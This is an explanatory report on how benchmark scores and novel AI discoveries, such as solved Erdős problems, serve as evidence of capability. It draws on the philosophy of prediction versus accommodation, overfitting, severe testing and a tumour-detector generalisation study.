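# New Discoveries and Benchmark Scores as Evidence of AI Capability

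## What capability claims, benchmarks and discoveries are

People have mostly judged what AI systems can do by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on every system. Increasingly, they can also use discoveries, which are theorems, software flaws and other facts that nobody knew before an AI system found them. Suppose one model scores 95% on a test whose answers may have leaked into its training data, and another answers a single question that nobody had been able to answer. Which result is better evidence of capability?

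A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do under stated conditions of cost, tools and human help. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives a template for such claims: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. Each "some" is a blank to fill in. Two people who disagree about whether "AI can do mathematics" may have filled in the blanks differently.

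### Existence, rate and comparison

An existence claim is a claim that a system can do something at least sometimes. A rate claim is about how often a system succeeds on a defined set of tasks. A comparative claim is a claim that one system is better than another, or than people, at a kind of task.

One experiment can bear on capability claims, benchmarks and discoveries. The twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps the main online list of them. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models one attempt at each, with no human guidance and a $300 budget per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

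Bloom had chosen only problems whose solution, if a human had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The existence claim is that Astra can sometimes settle such a problem unaided, and a single success would have been enough to establish it. The rate claim is that Astra settles about 3% of these problems at about $300 per problem, and it is incomplete without that spending figure. When Adamczewski and Bloom tried again, less systematically and often with more money per attempt, Astra settled five of the 68 at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

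The comparative claim is that Astra is better at these problems than the other four models. Astra solved two and the others solved none, which is a slim margin. If Astra and a given rival were equally good, and luck decided which of them solved each of the two problems, Astra would get both a quarter of the time. The repeat runs are stronger evidence, because Astra solved the same two problems in all ten attempts, each time for under $300. Luck doesn't explain that consistency, so the gap on these two problems is probably real, but it may not extend to mathematics in general. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of state-of-the-art performance, warns that people often read a top ranking as broad superiority when the underlying evidence is narrow or mixed.

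The distinction matters because good evidence for one kind of claim can be nearly worthless for another. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving any given open problem has about a 63% chance of solving at least one if it is run on a thousand of them. If it does solve one, its owner can truthfully announce that the system solves open problems, even though it will fail on nearly every problem that other people bring to it.

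Failures can also mislead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the 68 conjectures. But Adamczewski and Bloom mention that the month before, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question about polynomial maps, and had credited its discovery to work with the same model. A score of zero puts a rough upper limit on a system's success rate under the test's conditions, but it doesn't show that the system can never succeed, especially when working with an expert.

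Some philosophers would not call an occasional success a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account by Harding and Sharadin in which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That is closer to a claim that the system has a high success rate. Counting occasional successes is still useful in practice, because one proof of an important theorem, or one working attack on a bank's software, can matter a good deal even if the system rarely produces such things.

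### How a test's answers reach a model

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting each next piece. In later rounds, they train it on questions and tasks, adjusting the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. After training, they keep the numbers fixed and test the model. In the simplest tests, a program gives the model a list of questions and compares its output with an answer key.

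Automated benchmarks are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, which is much of their appeal. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose. However, popular benchmarks end up on the web and then in training data, so a model may simply reproduce answers it has trained on.

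Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, illustrate the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answers. Their scores alone cannot distinguish them. Models are harder to judge because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data. Still, the student who saw the answers might have scored 92% without them. Likewise, a model that scores 95% on a leaked test may have the ability being tested, but the score is weaker evidence of it than it appears.

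Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or closely related material, in what a model was trained on or can look up. How closely related the material must be is partly a matter of judgement. The technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two of Nvidia's models, describes a check in which a language model compares training items with benchmark questions. The check counts an item as contaminating if it copies the question, restates the same problem in other words, or has a solution that yields the benchmark's answer (for example, because the benchmark question is a special case or a key step). A further label covers items that share only a method with the benchmark question, and training on these is similar to a student doing practice problems.

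The second half of the definition, "or can look up", is newer. Textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) define contamination as test data in the training set, verbatim or paraphrased. That definition was adequate when models only answered questions. Many models now search the web and run programs during a test, and Angulo and colleagues count finding the answers that way as contamination. For example, a model asked to repair a piece of software may find the original repair in the project's stored history. They also describe a private medical test whose questions were never leaked but were based on published case reports that were already on the web.

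The tools come from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition, with four required parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; some management of what text the model has in front of it; and controls that do not depend on the model's obedience. Macedo's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude is the model and everything around it is the harness. (Confusingly, engineers also use the word for the software that administers a benchmark.)

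A person can do part of a harness's job by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Liam Price, an amateur who works on Erdős problems, asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats until a solution passes. The same model might well have failed if he had asked it only once.

So a score describes how a model performs in a particular harness, with a particular budget and particular prompts. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), says that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about capability rather than a measurement of it, and that it rests on a theory,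 usually unstated, of what being capable at the task means.

### What counts as a discovery

In this report, a discovery is a true result that nobody knew before and that other people can check. Such results are attractive as evidence of capability because a truly novel prediction cannot come straight out of the training data, as RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) observes. If an experiment or a proof then confirms the prediction, memorisation cannot explain it.

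The same commentary rightly urges caution about the word "novel". Anyone can combine a few well-known facts into a correct statement that no one has written down, but it is hard to find one that matters. The definition above leaves out importance because specialists disagree about it, but importance and difficulty both matter when judging what a discovery implies about its discoverer. Even a problem's fame is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked.

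Many of the cases come from mathematics. An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known answer, usually a conjecture that no one has proved or disproved. An ordinary proof is an argument in words and symbols that other mathematicians check by reading it. A formal proof spells out the argument in a language such as Lean, so that a small trusted program can check every step. As Tao puts it, the proof's correctness then no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. Bloom checked this for each statement that software had translated into Lean for the 68 conjectures.

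Other discoveries come from computer security. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. Someone can check a reported vulnerability by trying the attack on a copy of the program, or the people who maintain the program can confirm the flaw and repair it.

### The tipster, and four questions

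Philosophers distinguish prediction, which is a theory's or model's success on evidence that played no part in building it, from accommodation, which is success on evidence it was built or selected to fit. A racing tipster who names the winner before the race is predicting. Explaining afterwards why that horse was bound to win is accommodation, and is much easier. Predictions can also be about past events. A tipster who heard no news all weekend could still predict Saturday's winners on Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces a long argument over predictivism, the view that prediction deserves more credit than accommodation.

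The distinction between fitted and unfitted success does not fully match the distinction between benchmarks and discoveries. A high score on a leaked test may be accommodation, or fitted success. Solving an open problem looks like prediction, or unfitted success, and so does a high score on a test whose answers the examiners knew but kept secret.

To judge what a discovery shows about an AI system's capability, a reader needs to know whether the result was new, how many attempts were made, how much people helped, and how often such a result would turn up anyway. Most of these questions come from a complaint by Tao, who observes that the public evidence on AI and mathematics comes largely from announcements that leave out the number of attempts, the human assistance, the computing cost and the overlap with earlier literature.

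Price's own record, as reported by Quanta Magazine, shows why each question is needed. In December 2025, Price and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own and that no human had solved before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, so the result failed the test of novelty. Ten days later, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, which passes that test as far as anyone knows, because nobody could find an earlier solution.

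Quanta Magazine doesn't report how many problems in the batches the model made no progress on. Without that count, the success on problem 728 supports an existence claim but hardly any claim about the model's success rate. Such counts are usually missing. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements without these counts "a numerator without a denominator".

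Barreto and Price also helped through their prompts. They had noticed that the model made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem seem easier than it was. Barreto then used a second AI tool, Aristotle, to certify the logic of the proof. None of this supplied the mathematical idea, but the claim "GPT-5.2 can solve Problem 728" is true only when the model is prompted this way.

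Bloom's list gives a rough figure for how often open problems would be solved anyway. From January 2024 to August 2025, before most of the AI-assisted solutions, 111 problems on it moved from "open" to "solved", between five and six a month, though some of those had been solved years earlier. Nobody had seriously attempted many of the easier ones. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that when an AI system solves a problem that has stood for fifty years, the more likely explanation for the delay is often that nobody had really tried.

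## Why a successful prediction might support a theory more than a fitted result

In 1869, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and saw that their chemical properties recurred at regular intervals. He took the gaps in this pattern to be undiscovered elements, and in 1871 he published detailed descriptions of three of them, which he called eka-aluminium, eka-boron and eka-silicon. Chemists later found all three: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. Gallium's discoverer, Lecoq de Boisbaudran, first gave its density as 4.9 grams per cubic centimetre, but Mendeleev expected 6.0. Mendeleev got him to check, and the corrected figure was 5.9 (STEM Learning, 2016).

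The table also had places for the 62 elements that chemists already knew. Sodium fits it as well as gallium does, but Mendeleev knew about sodium when he drew up the table. Predictivists therefore think gallium is stronger evidence for it.

The general argument is older than the table, and Barnes traces it in *The Paradox of Predictivism* to a competition the French Academy held in 1819. Augustin Fresnel entered with a theory that light is a wave. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel were right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. Another scientist, Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot.

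Nobody can observe light waves directly, and critics of theories about unobservable things had long complained that a clever theorist could adjust one to fit any facts. The English polymath William Whewell thought that successes like Fresnel's answered this complaint. He argued that luck could not account for a correct forecast of something so unexpected, and that the theory behind it must therefore be true. The philosopher John Stuart Mill disagreed. He wrote that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them any weight.

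### When a fact counts as new

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, the twentieth-century philosophers who did most to make prediction the mark of good science, thought of novelty in terms of time. Evidence has temporal novelty if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Gallium, unlike sodium, meets this condition. Lakatos judged research programmes by whether their successive theories predicted such facts.

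Mercury's orbit is a problem for this definition. The orbit slowly rotates, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. By the temporal standard, it was old evidence and should have counted for less. But according to the philosopher Elie Zahar, writing in 1973, Einstein had not used it in constructing his theory. Zahar and, after him, John Worrall therefore developed a different standard, use-novelty, under which evidence is novel if the theorist did not use it in building the theory, even if it was already known. In *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, Douglas and Magnus describe how most philosophers adopted this standard and the difficulty it created. It can be very hard to find out what a theorist had in mind, whereas it is usually easy to find out when someone discovered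 a fact.

Roger White's 2003 definitions distinguish prediction from accommodation by whether the theorist designed her theory to entail the data, that is, so that the data follow logically from it. These definitions, too, do not depend on dates.

Worrall later put the emphasis on which facts a theorist needed to build a theory, rather than which ones she actually used. For example, both Ptolemy and Copernicus already knew that the planets sometimes appear to stop, move backwards for a while and then carry on. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to give the planets extra circular motions and set the speeds of those motions using the observations he wanted to explain. In Copernicus's theory, the earth goes round the sun, so it must periodically overtake some planets, which then seem to move backwards. He needed no observations of backward motion to get that result. In Worrall's view,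 the already known fact therefore strongly supports Copernicus's theory and gives Ptolemy's little or no support.

Fitted evidence can still be useful. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it by shining the lamp through two slits and measuring the bands of light and dark. For someone who already accepts that light is a wave, the bands are excellent evidence for that wavelength, but they are no reason to accept the wave theory itself. Once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, the theory predicts the pattern that light from the lamp will make through a single slit. If the prediction is correct, it supports the wavelength and the wave theory together.

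In *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, Scerri and Worrall (2001) apply this to gallium. De Boisbaudran found it without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction, so he could just as easily have found it in 1868, a year before the first table. Mendeleev would then have had gallium among his data, but he wouldn't have needed it to arrive at his scheme. They call it "frankly bizarre" to think that gallium would then have counted for significantly less.

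### The objection from logic

Even use-novelty depends on facts about a theorist's biography. Many philosophers think such facts are irrelevant to confirmation, because the logical relation between a theory and a piece of evidence is the same whichever came first and whatever anybody intended. George Schlesinger wrote that the moment when someone thought of a theory is a "fortuitous" factor, with no bearing on how far the evidence confirms it. Barnes points out that scientific papers rarely record what their authors knew and intended, so if such things mattered, scientists would need historians' help to decide which theories to believe. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, adds that predictivism seems to make ignorance a virtue, since a theorist would do better not to know a fact than to know it and use it.

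Paul Horwich argued in 1982 that once we know a theory fits the data, it adds nothing to learn that its author required it to fit. As an analogy, suppose Horwich owns a green car, and we want to know whether the previous owner painted it an ineradicable green. Horwich thought that, once we know the car is green, it makes no difference whether he insisted on a green car when he bought it. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) shows that it does make a difference. If Horwich insisted on green, the car was already green when he bought it, which makes it more likely that the previous owner painted it. How someone arrived at a theory can likewise be evidence.

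In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave a better explanation of why prediction only seems to matter. He observed that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis more credible. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

Colin Howson turned this into an argument about probabilities. Suppose that two rival frameworks each start with a 20% chance of being true. The first entails a certain fact. The second contains an adjustable number with ten equally likely values, only one of which yields the fact, so the version with that value starts at 2%. Once the fact is observed, the first framework and the adjusted version of the second both fit it perfectly, but the first is still ten times as probable. It has this advantage only because it was more probable before the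 fact was known. Howson's historical example of an adjusted theory is Newton's theory with a slightly flattened sun, where the theorist chooses the amount of flattening to match Mercury's orbit.

Predictivists can accept most of this by separating two versions of their view. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself. Weak predictivism holds that prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible, such as a reliable method or the absence of special pleading. On the weak view, prediction is of little use to someone who can already observe that other thing directly. Mill, Keynes, Horwich and Schlesinger were attacking strong predictivism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes White's remark that the weak kind "is not controversial". The main dispute is over what prediction is a sign of, and how good a sign it is.

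### A person who predicts coin tosses

Maher describes two people and an apparently normal coin. The first person watches 99 tosses, reads back the results, which look random, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. The second writes down 100 results before anyone tosses the coin. Her first 99 turn out to be correct, and she also predicted heads for the 100th. Both people have asserted the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But the people Maher consulted thought heads on the next toss had about an even chance in the first case and was nearly certain in the second.

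They reasoned that the second person must have some way of telling how the coin will land. Suppose the chance that anyone has such a method is only one in a billion billion. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is much smaller, about one in 600 billion billion billion, so a method is by far the better explanation. The first person has given no sign of a method, since anyone can read back a list.

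The same calculation works for less spectacular feats. If one person in a thousand could foresee coin tosses and somebody called ten in a row, skill and luck would be about equally good explanations, and her next call would have about a 75% chance of being right. (Magnus and Callender complain that some arguments from predictive success to truth leave out this starting frequency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*.)

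Let r be the probability that the method behind a hypothesis is completely reliable, given everything we have seen, and let d be the probability that the hypothesis is true if the method is no better than chance. The probability of the hypothesis is then r + (1 − r)d. Successful prediction raises r, while accommodation barely changes it. Maher proves that the predicted hypothesis is more probable than the accommodated one, given some assumptions that he thinks normally hold in science.

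Under different assumptions, prediction can be a bad sign. Suppose the experimenter tossed the coin 100 times in advance and shows people the first 99 results only if the 100th was heads. Anyone who reads back the list and adds "heads" will be right, but someone who predicted the 99 results without seeing them and then says "heads" will be wrong, because the results are hidden only when the 100th toss was tails.

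Howson and Allan Franklin disputed Maher's analysis in 1991. Howson favours a Keynesian view, on which the second person's success reveals an independent ground for her hypothesis, namely whatever method she has, and all the support for the hypothesis comes from that ground. Maher can accept this, because he claims that successful prediction is how we discover that the ground exists.

Marc Lange raised a different difficulty in 2001 by changing the example so that the 99 results alternate, starting with tails. Both people now say that the 100th toss will be heads, and it hardly matters who saw the earlier tosses, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concludes that Maher's original example works because a random-looking list is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims so unrelated that confirming one gives no reason to believe the next. When somebody predicts such a list correctly, we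 infer that something connects the results after all. In the alternating case, we can already see the connection. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that Maher's account is best read as a less well formulated version of Worrall's own, in which the order of events does not matter in itself.

### Did chemists care about the predictions?

Maher thought the history of chemistry supported him. Chemists had doubted that looking for numerical patterns among the elements was a sensible method. When John Newlands presented an earlier arrangement to the Chemical Society in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Maher says that after gallium and scandium were discovered, chemists came to expect the third predicted element as well. The amount of data can't explain the change, since the table had gone from fitting 62 elements to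 64. Maher infers that the successful predictions had convinced chemists that Mendeleev's method worked. The philosopher Peter Lipton gave much the same account: "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions". Both pointed to the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882.

The Royal Society awarded the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had essentially the same table but had predicted no new elements. Scerri and Worrall looked up the citation and found that the Society had praised the "marvellous regularity" among elements chemists already knew, without mentioning any new ones.

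The historian Stephen Brush had searched more widely, through chemistry journals and textbooks. He concluded that many chemists gave extra credit for predicting a new element, though not thirty-one times as much as for fitting an old one, which is roughly what Lipton's sixty against two would require. Scerri and Worrall think Brush's own figures weaken his conclusion. Of 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 that mentioned the periodic law, 132 left out the successful predictions, as did 33 of the 76 textbooks that covered the law. Brush ranked the new elements third among chemists' reasons for accepting the law, after its fit with the known elements and its useful corrections to their atomic weights.

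These counts are only indirect evidence. Regardless of what persuaded them that the law was true, a textbook author might omit gallium because students would never come across it. Douglas and Magnus think it is still unclear what persuaded the chemists, because many famous episodes in science combine a striking prediction with an elegant account of known facts.

The popular story also leaves out the predictions that failed. *Mendeleev's predictions* counts eleven besides the famous three, most of them made in passing, and judges them "less uniformly successful". Scerri and Worrall discuss a list of nine that took longer to settle, of which five succeeded and four failed. One of the failures was an element supposed to make up the ether, the medium through which physicists thought light travelled. Mendeleev worked out an atomic weight of 0.17 for it and took it as seriously as he had taken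 gallium.

The failures weaken Maher's inference, since three successes out of three would be better evidence of a reliable method than eight out of twelve. But the inference still has some force, because Mendeleev had specified the famous three in detail. A loose guess that some element was missing would have been much easier to get right.

### Aiming at the truth, and fudging

White and others have pointed out that a popular argument for predictivism is confused. The argument is that if a theorist built her theory to fit a fact, that explains why it fits, whereas if she didn't, only the truth of the theory could explain the fit. But whether a theory entails a fact is a matter of logic, and it needs no causal explanation, any more than the fact that seven is prime does.

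White's repair was to change what needs explaining to why the theorist chose a theory that entails the fact, out of all the theories she might have chosen. If she designed the theory to entail the fact, her choice isn't evidence of how good she is at finding true theories. If she didn't, one likely explanation is that her way of choosing theories was reliably aimed at the truth. White compares her to an archer, whose bullseye is evidence of good aim unless somebody painted the target around the arrow after it landed.

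White considers this a strong form of predictivism. Even people with all the scientific community's evidence could not directly observe how reliable its instruments, senses and ways of weighing evidence were, so they would still learn something from a successful prediction. Prediction is still a sign of reliability, as it is for Maher, but White's version is stronger because no one can ever fully observe that reliability.

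Lipton's explanation is that a theorist who has an awkward fact to explain may be tempted to fudge her theory to fit it. For example, eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances gave off something called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, a few defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A theorist can't fudge her theory to fit a fact she doesn't know, so successful predictions are free of this suspicion.

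Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory has been fudged, especially when it is their own, so it is useful to know whether they had any opportunity to fudge it. Scerri and Worrall object that suspicion has no place in an objective account of evidence, and that experts would settle the matter by examining the theory. They seem right about phlogiston's negative weight, which even some of the theory's supporters found unconvincing. Their objection is less convincing for a theory with dozens of small assumptions, each of which looks reasonable by itself.

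People can also fudge data. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that this gives accommodation an advantage, because data that came before a theory are less likely to have been manipulated or invented to suit it. De Boisbaudran's figure for the density of gallium raises this worry, because he changed it from 4.9 to 5.9 after Mendeleev told him what to expect. Scerri and Worrall think it extremely unlikely that he fudged the result, since he firmly insisted that Mendeleev had played no part in the discovery. But the worry could not arise for a density that chemists had measured before Mendeleev began his work.

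### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain more exactly what can go wrong. Measurements contain errors. A theorist who overfits, making her theory match the measurements too closely, will build those errors into it, and the theory will then do badly on new measurements. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting.

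Suppose that some quantity y is really twice x, and that each measurement of y is off by one unit, alternately too high and too low. The measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 3, 7 and 7. One scientist draws the straight line that comes closest to them, which is y = 1 + 1.6x. Another wants a perfect fit. Fitelson and Sharber note in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem* that a wiggly enough curve will pass through any number of points exactly, and for four points a cubic curve (one with terms up to x³) is enough.

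| x | True value | Measured value | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 5 (new) | 10 | 11 | 9.0 | −5 |

The cubic curve passes through all of the first four points, while the line misses each of them. On the fifth point, the line is off by 2 and the curve is off by 16. A scientist who waits for the fifth measurement before fitting a curve can find an even more complicated one that passes through all five points, but its perfect fit will again be no guide to the sixth.

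So a successful prediction is evidence that a theorist has not overfitted, but there are other ways to check. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of that type gives to the existing data, minus one for each adjustable number. Suppose the typical error is known to be one unit. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both curves, the line scores −1.6 for fit, minus 2 for its two adjustable numbers, for a total of −3.6. The cubic scores 0 for fit, minus 4 for its four adjustable numbers, for a total of −4.0. The line therefore scores slightly higher, even before anyone has made the fifth measurement.

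Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny forms her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data first. If we can see both theories and work out their scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. If we don't know what the theories are, or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to score better. In some cases, there is no risk of overfitting. If a woman measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide, nobody would trust her more if she had guessed the width beforehand.

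Computer models of the mind and neural networks can have the same problem. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung warn psychologists that a computer model of the mind may match their data for reasons unrelated to how the mind works, and recommend judging such models by how well they generalise. Douglas and Magnus recount Paul Churchland's example of a neural network that learns to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can store each training example separately and then fail on new echoes.

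### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the distinction between prediction and accommodation is a rough substitute for a better one. In her view, support for a claim depends on whether it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false.

Some philosophers have argued that facts give no support to a theory built to fit them, because the theory was bound to fit them no matter what. Mayo replies that "no matter what" can mean either "whatever the facts were" or "whether or not the theory is true". For example, a teacher adds up her students' test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. Her claim would have fitted the scores whatever they had been. But a wrong average would not have fitted them, so her claim has passed about as severe a test as there could be, even though it was built entirely to fit the scores.

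In other cases, fitting a claim to the data does ruin the test. Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. Suppose a researcher examines 200 such pairs, none of which is really connected, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking connected by accident. About ten will look connected. If the researcher picks one of these and presents it as a finding, it has passed a very weak test, because at least one pair was almost certain to look connected. Hitchcock and Sober complain that Mayo has quietly changed her definition between the two examples. They say she asks whether this particular claim would have fitted if it were false when she discusses the average, but whether the procedure would have produced any fitting claim when she discusses nail-biting. Mayo accepts that there are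 two versions but maintains that they express a single idea.

Mendeleev's evidence looks different when judged by the severity of the tests. Chemists had known beryllium for decades, but its accepted atomic weight did not fit the periodic table, so Mendeleev proposed another value. Other chemists later calculated the weight from a gaseous beryllium compound, without using the table, and their result agreed with his. This was a severe test even though the element was already known, because the calculation could easily have contradicted him. Scerri and Worrall argue that such corrections should count at least as much as the discovery of new elements.

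Some of Mendeleev's famous predictions may have been less severe tests than they look. According to *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions of the properties of gallium*, de Boisbaudran and another chemist, Cleve, had predicted the possible existence of gallium and scandium using an older scheme that sorted similar elements into groups of three. If the older scheme also led chemists to expect these elements, finding them did little to show that Mendeleev's table was better. The paper treats germanium and Mendeleev's doubling of uranium's atomic weight from 120 to 240 as the successes that really belonged to the periodic table.

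### When the construction is in plain view

Barnes thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to how people build theories and too little to why they endorse them. On his account, a scientist who publicly endorses a theory before the evidence is in shows that she has some other reason to believe it. If the evidence then supports the theory, it also supports that reason. Mendeleev was willing to overturn accepted atomic weights based on his table, whereas Meyer thought it would be rash to do so on "so uncertain a starting-point". A chemist who could not evaluate the table for himself could still learn something from Mendeleev's confidence, and more once Mendeleev turned out to be right.

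Barnes's account applies to people who treat other scientists' judgements as evidence, as nearly everyone has to. Someone who has judged Mendeleev's reasons for herself has less need to rely on his confidence. David Harker similarly treats a theory's predictive success as a fallible sign of its explanatory power, and one we don't need when we can assess the explanation directly. He would prefer to drop the word "predictivism" because it might lead people to rate predictive success above equally good signs, such as endorsement by reliable scientists.

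If the weak view is right, a successful prediction adds less the more we can learn by inspecting the theory itself. Once we have checked a theory for fudges, counted its adjustable parts and confirmed that its author didn't need a particular fact to construct it, a successful prediction would add little. For the average test score or the width of a desk, it would add nothing. This might also explain why the Royal Society's citation could dwell on elements that were already known. The table was simple enough for chemists to see that Mendeleev hadn't made a separate assumption for each one.

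Syrjänen concludes that prediction has at best a modest advantage, in limited circumstances, and that a theorist can often offset it by accommodating more evidence. Douglas and Magnus view prediction more favourably. They point out that scientists rarely state their theories completely, and that formulas like Akaike's depend on assumptions that may not hold. Scientists never have the complete information that would remove prediction's advantage, and an outsider judging an AI model whose developer keeps the training data private has even less.

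## What counts as new for a trained model

Training fits an AI model to its training data, so a correct answer that was already in the data mostly shows that the training worked. People can also fit a claim about a model, such as "this model can do university physics", to the test scores they base it on. A developer who chose the model because of its score on a test has fitted the claim to that test, even if the training data included none of the test's questions.

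Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of physics questions correctly in the long run. On a 200-question test, chance typically moves a version's score about three points up or down. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score about 76%. The developer releases that version and announces its score. Although no answers leaked, the extra six points are accommodation and will disappear on the next test.

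So a leaked answer spoils the evidence about what the model has learned, and tuning to a benchmark the evidence for the claim. A new theorem largely avoids both problems, because nobody had an answer to leak or to tune the model towards. The developer could still have tuned the model for that kind of problem, or run twenty versions and reported only the one that found a proof.

### A tumour detector in two hospitals

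Engineers call every output of a model a prediction, even its output for an image that was in its training data. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ask how many of these outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense. Adapting White's definitions, they call a correct output for a given input an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise. They mean "selected" fairly literally, because training picks one setting of the network's internal numbers from the enormous range its design allows.

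Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer on an unseen input usually isn't a prediction, although it looks like one by these definitions, and illustrate this with a small experiment. They trained an image-recognition network from scratch to detect breast cancer that had spread, using up to 32,000 images of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher cancer rating to a random cancerous image than to a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1. On slides from the same hospital that they had kept out of training, the network averaged 0.98 over five training runs. On 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently, it averaged 0.94.

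In their view, training selects a model for patterns rather than for individual images. An unseen image from the first hospital has the same cancer and stain patterns as the training images, so they class a correct answer on it as pure accommodation. An image from the second hospital has the same cancer patterns but an unfamiliar stain, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would need an image that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer would then be luck.

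To place outputs between these extremes, they use the list of 512 numbers by which the network represents an image just before it gives its answer. Call this list z(x) for an image x, scaled so that its length as a vector is 1. If x₁ to xₖ are the k training images with the closest representations, the prediction score is

S(x) = [‖z(x) − z(x₁)‖ + … + ‖z(x) − z(xₖ)‖] / (k√2)

S is the average distance to those k images, divided by √2. None of the 512 numbers is negative, so two lists can be at most √2 apart. S therefore ranges from 0, when the image's list is identical to those of its neighbours in the training data, to 1, when it is at right angles to all of them.

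With k = 10, the median score for images from the second hospital was 0.11 when the network was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. For a single neighbour, those scores correspond to angles of about 9 and 15 degrees. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. The network was also less confident about images with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most of the successful outputs of such models are closer to accommodation, and that the models do worst on the inputs where success would be most impressive.

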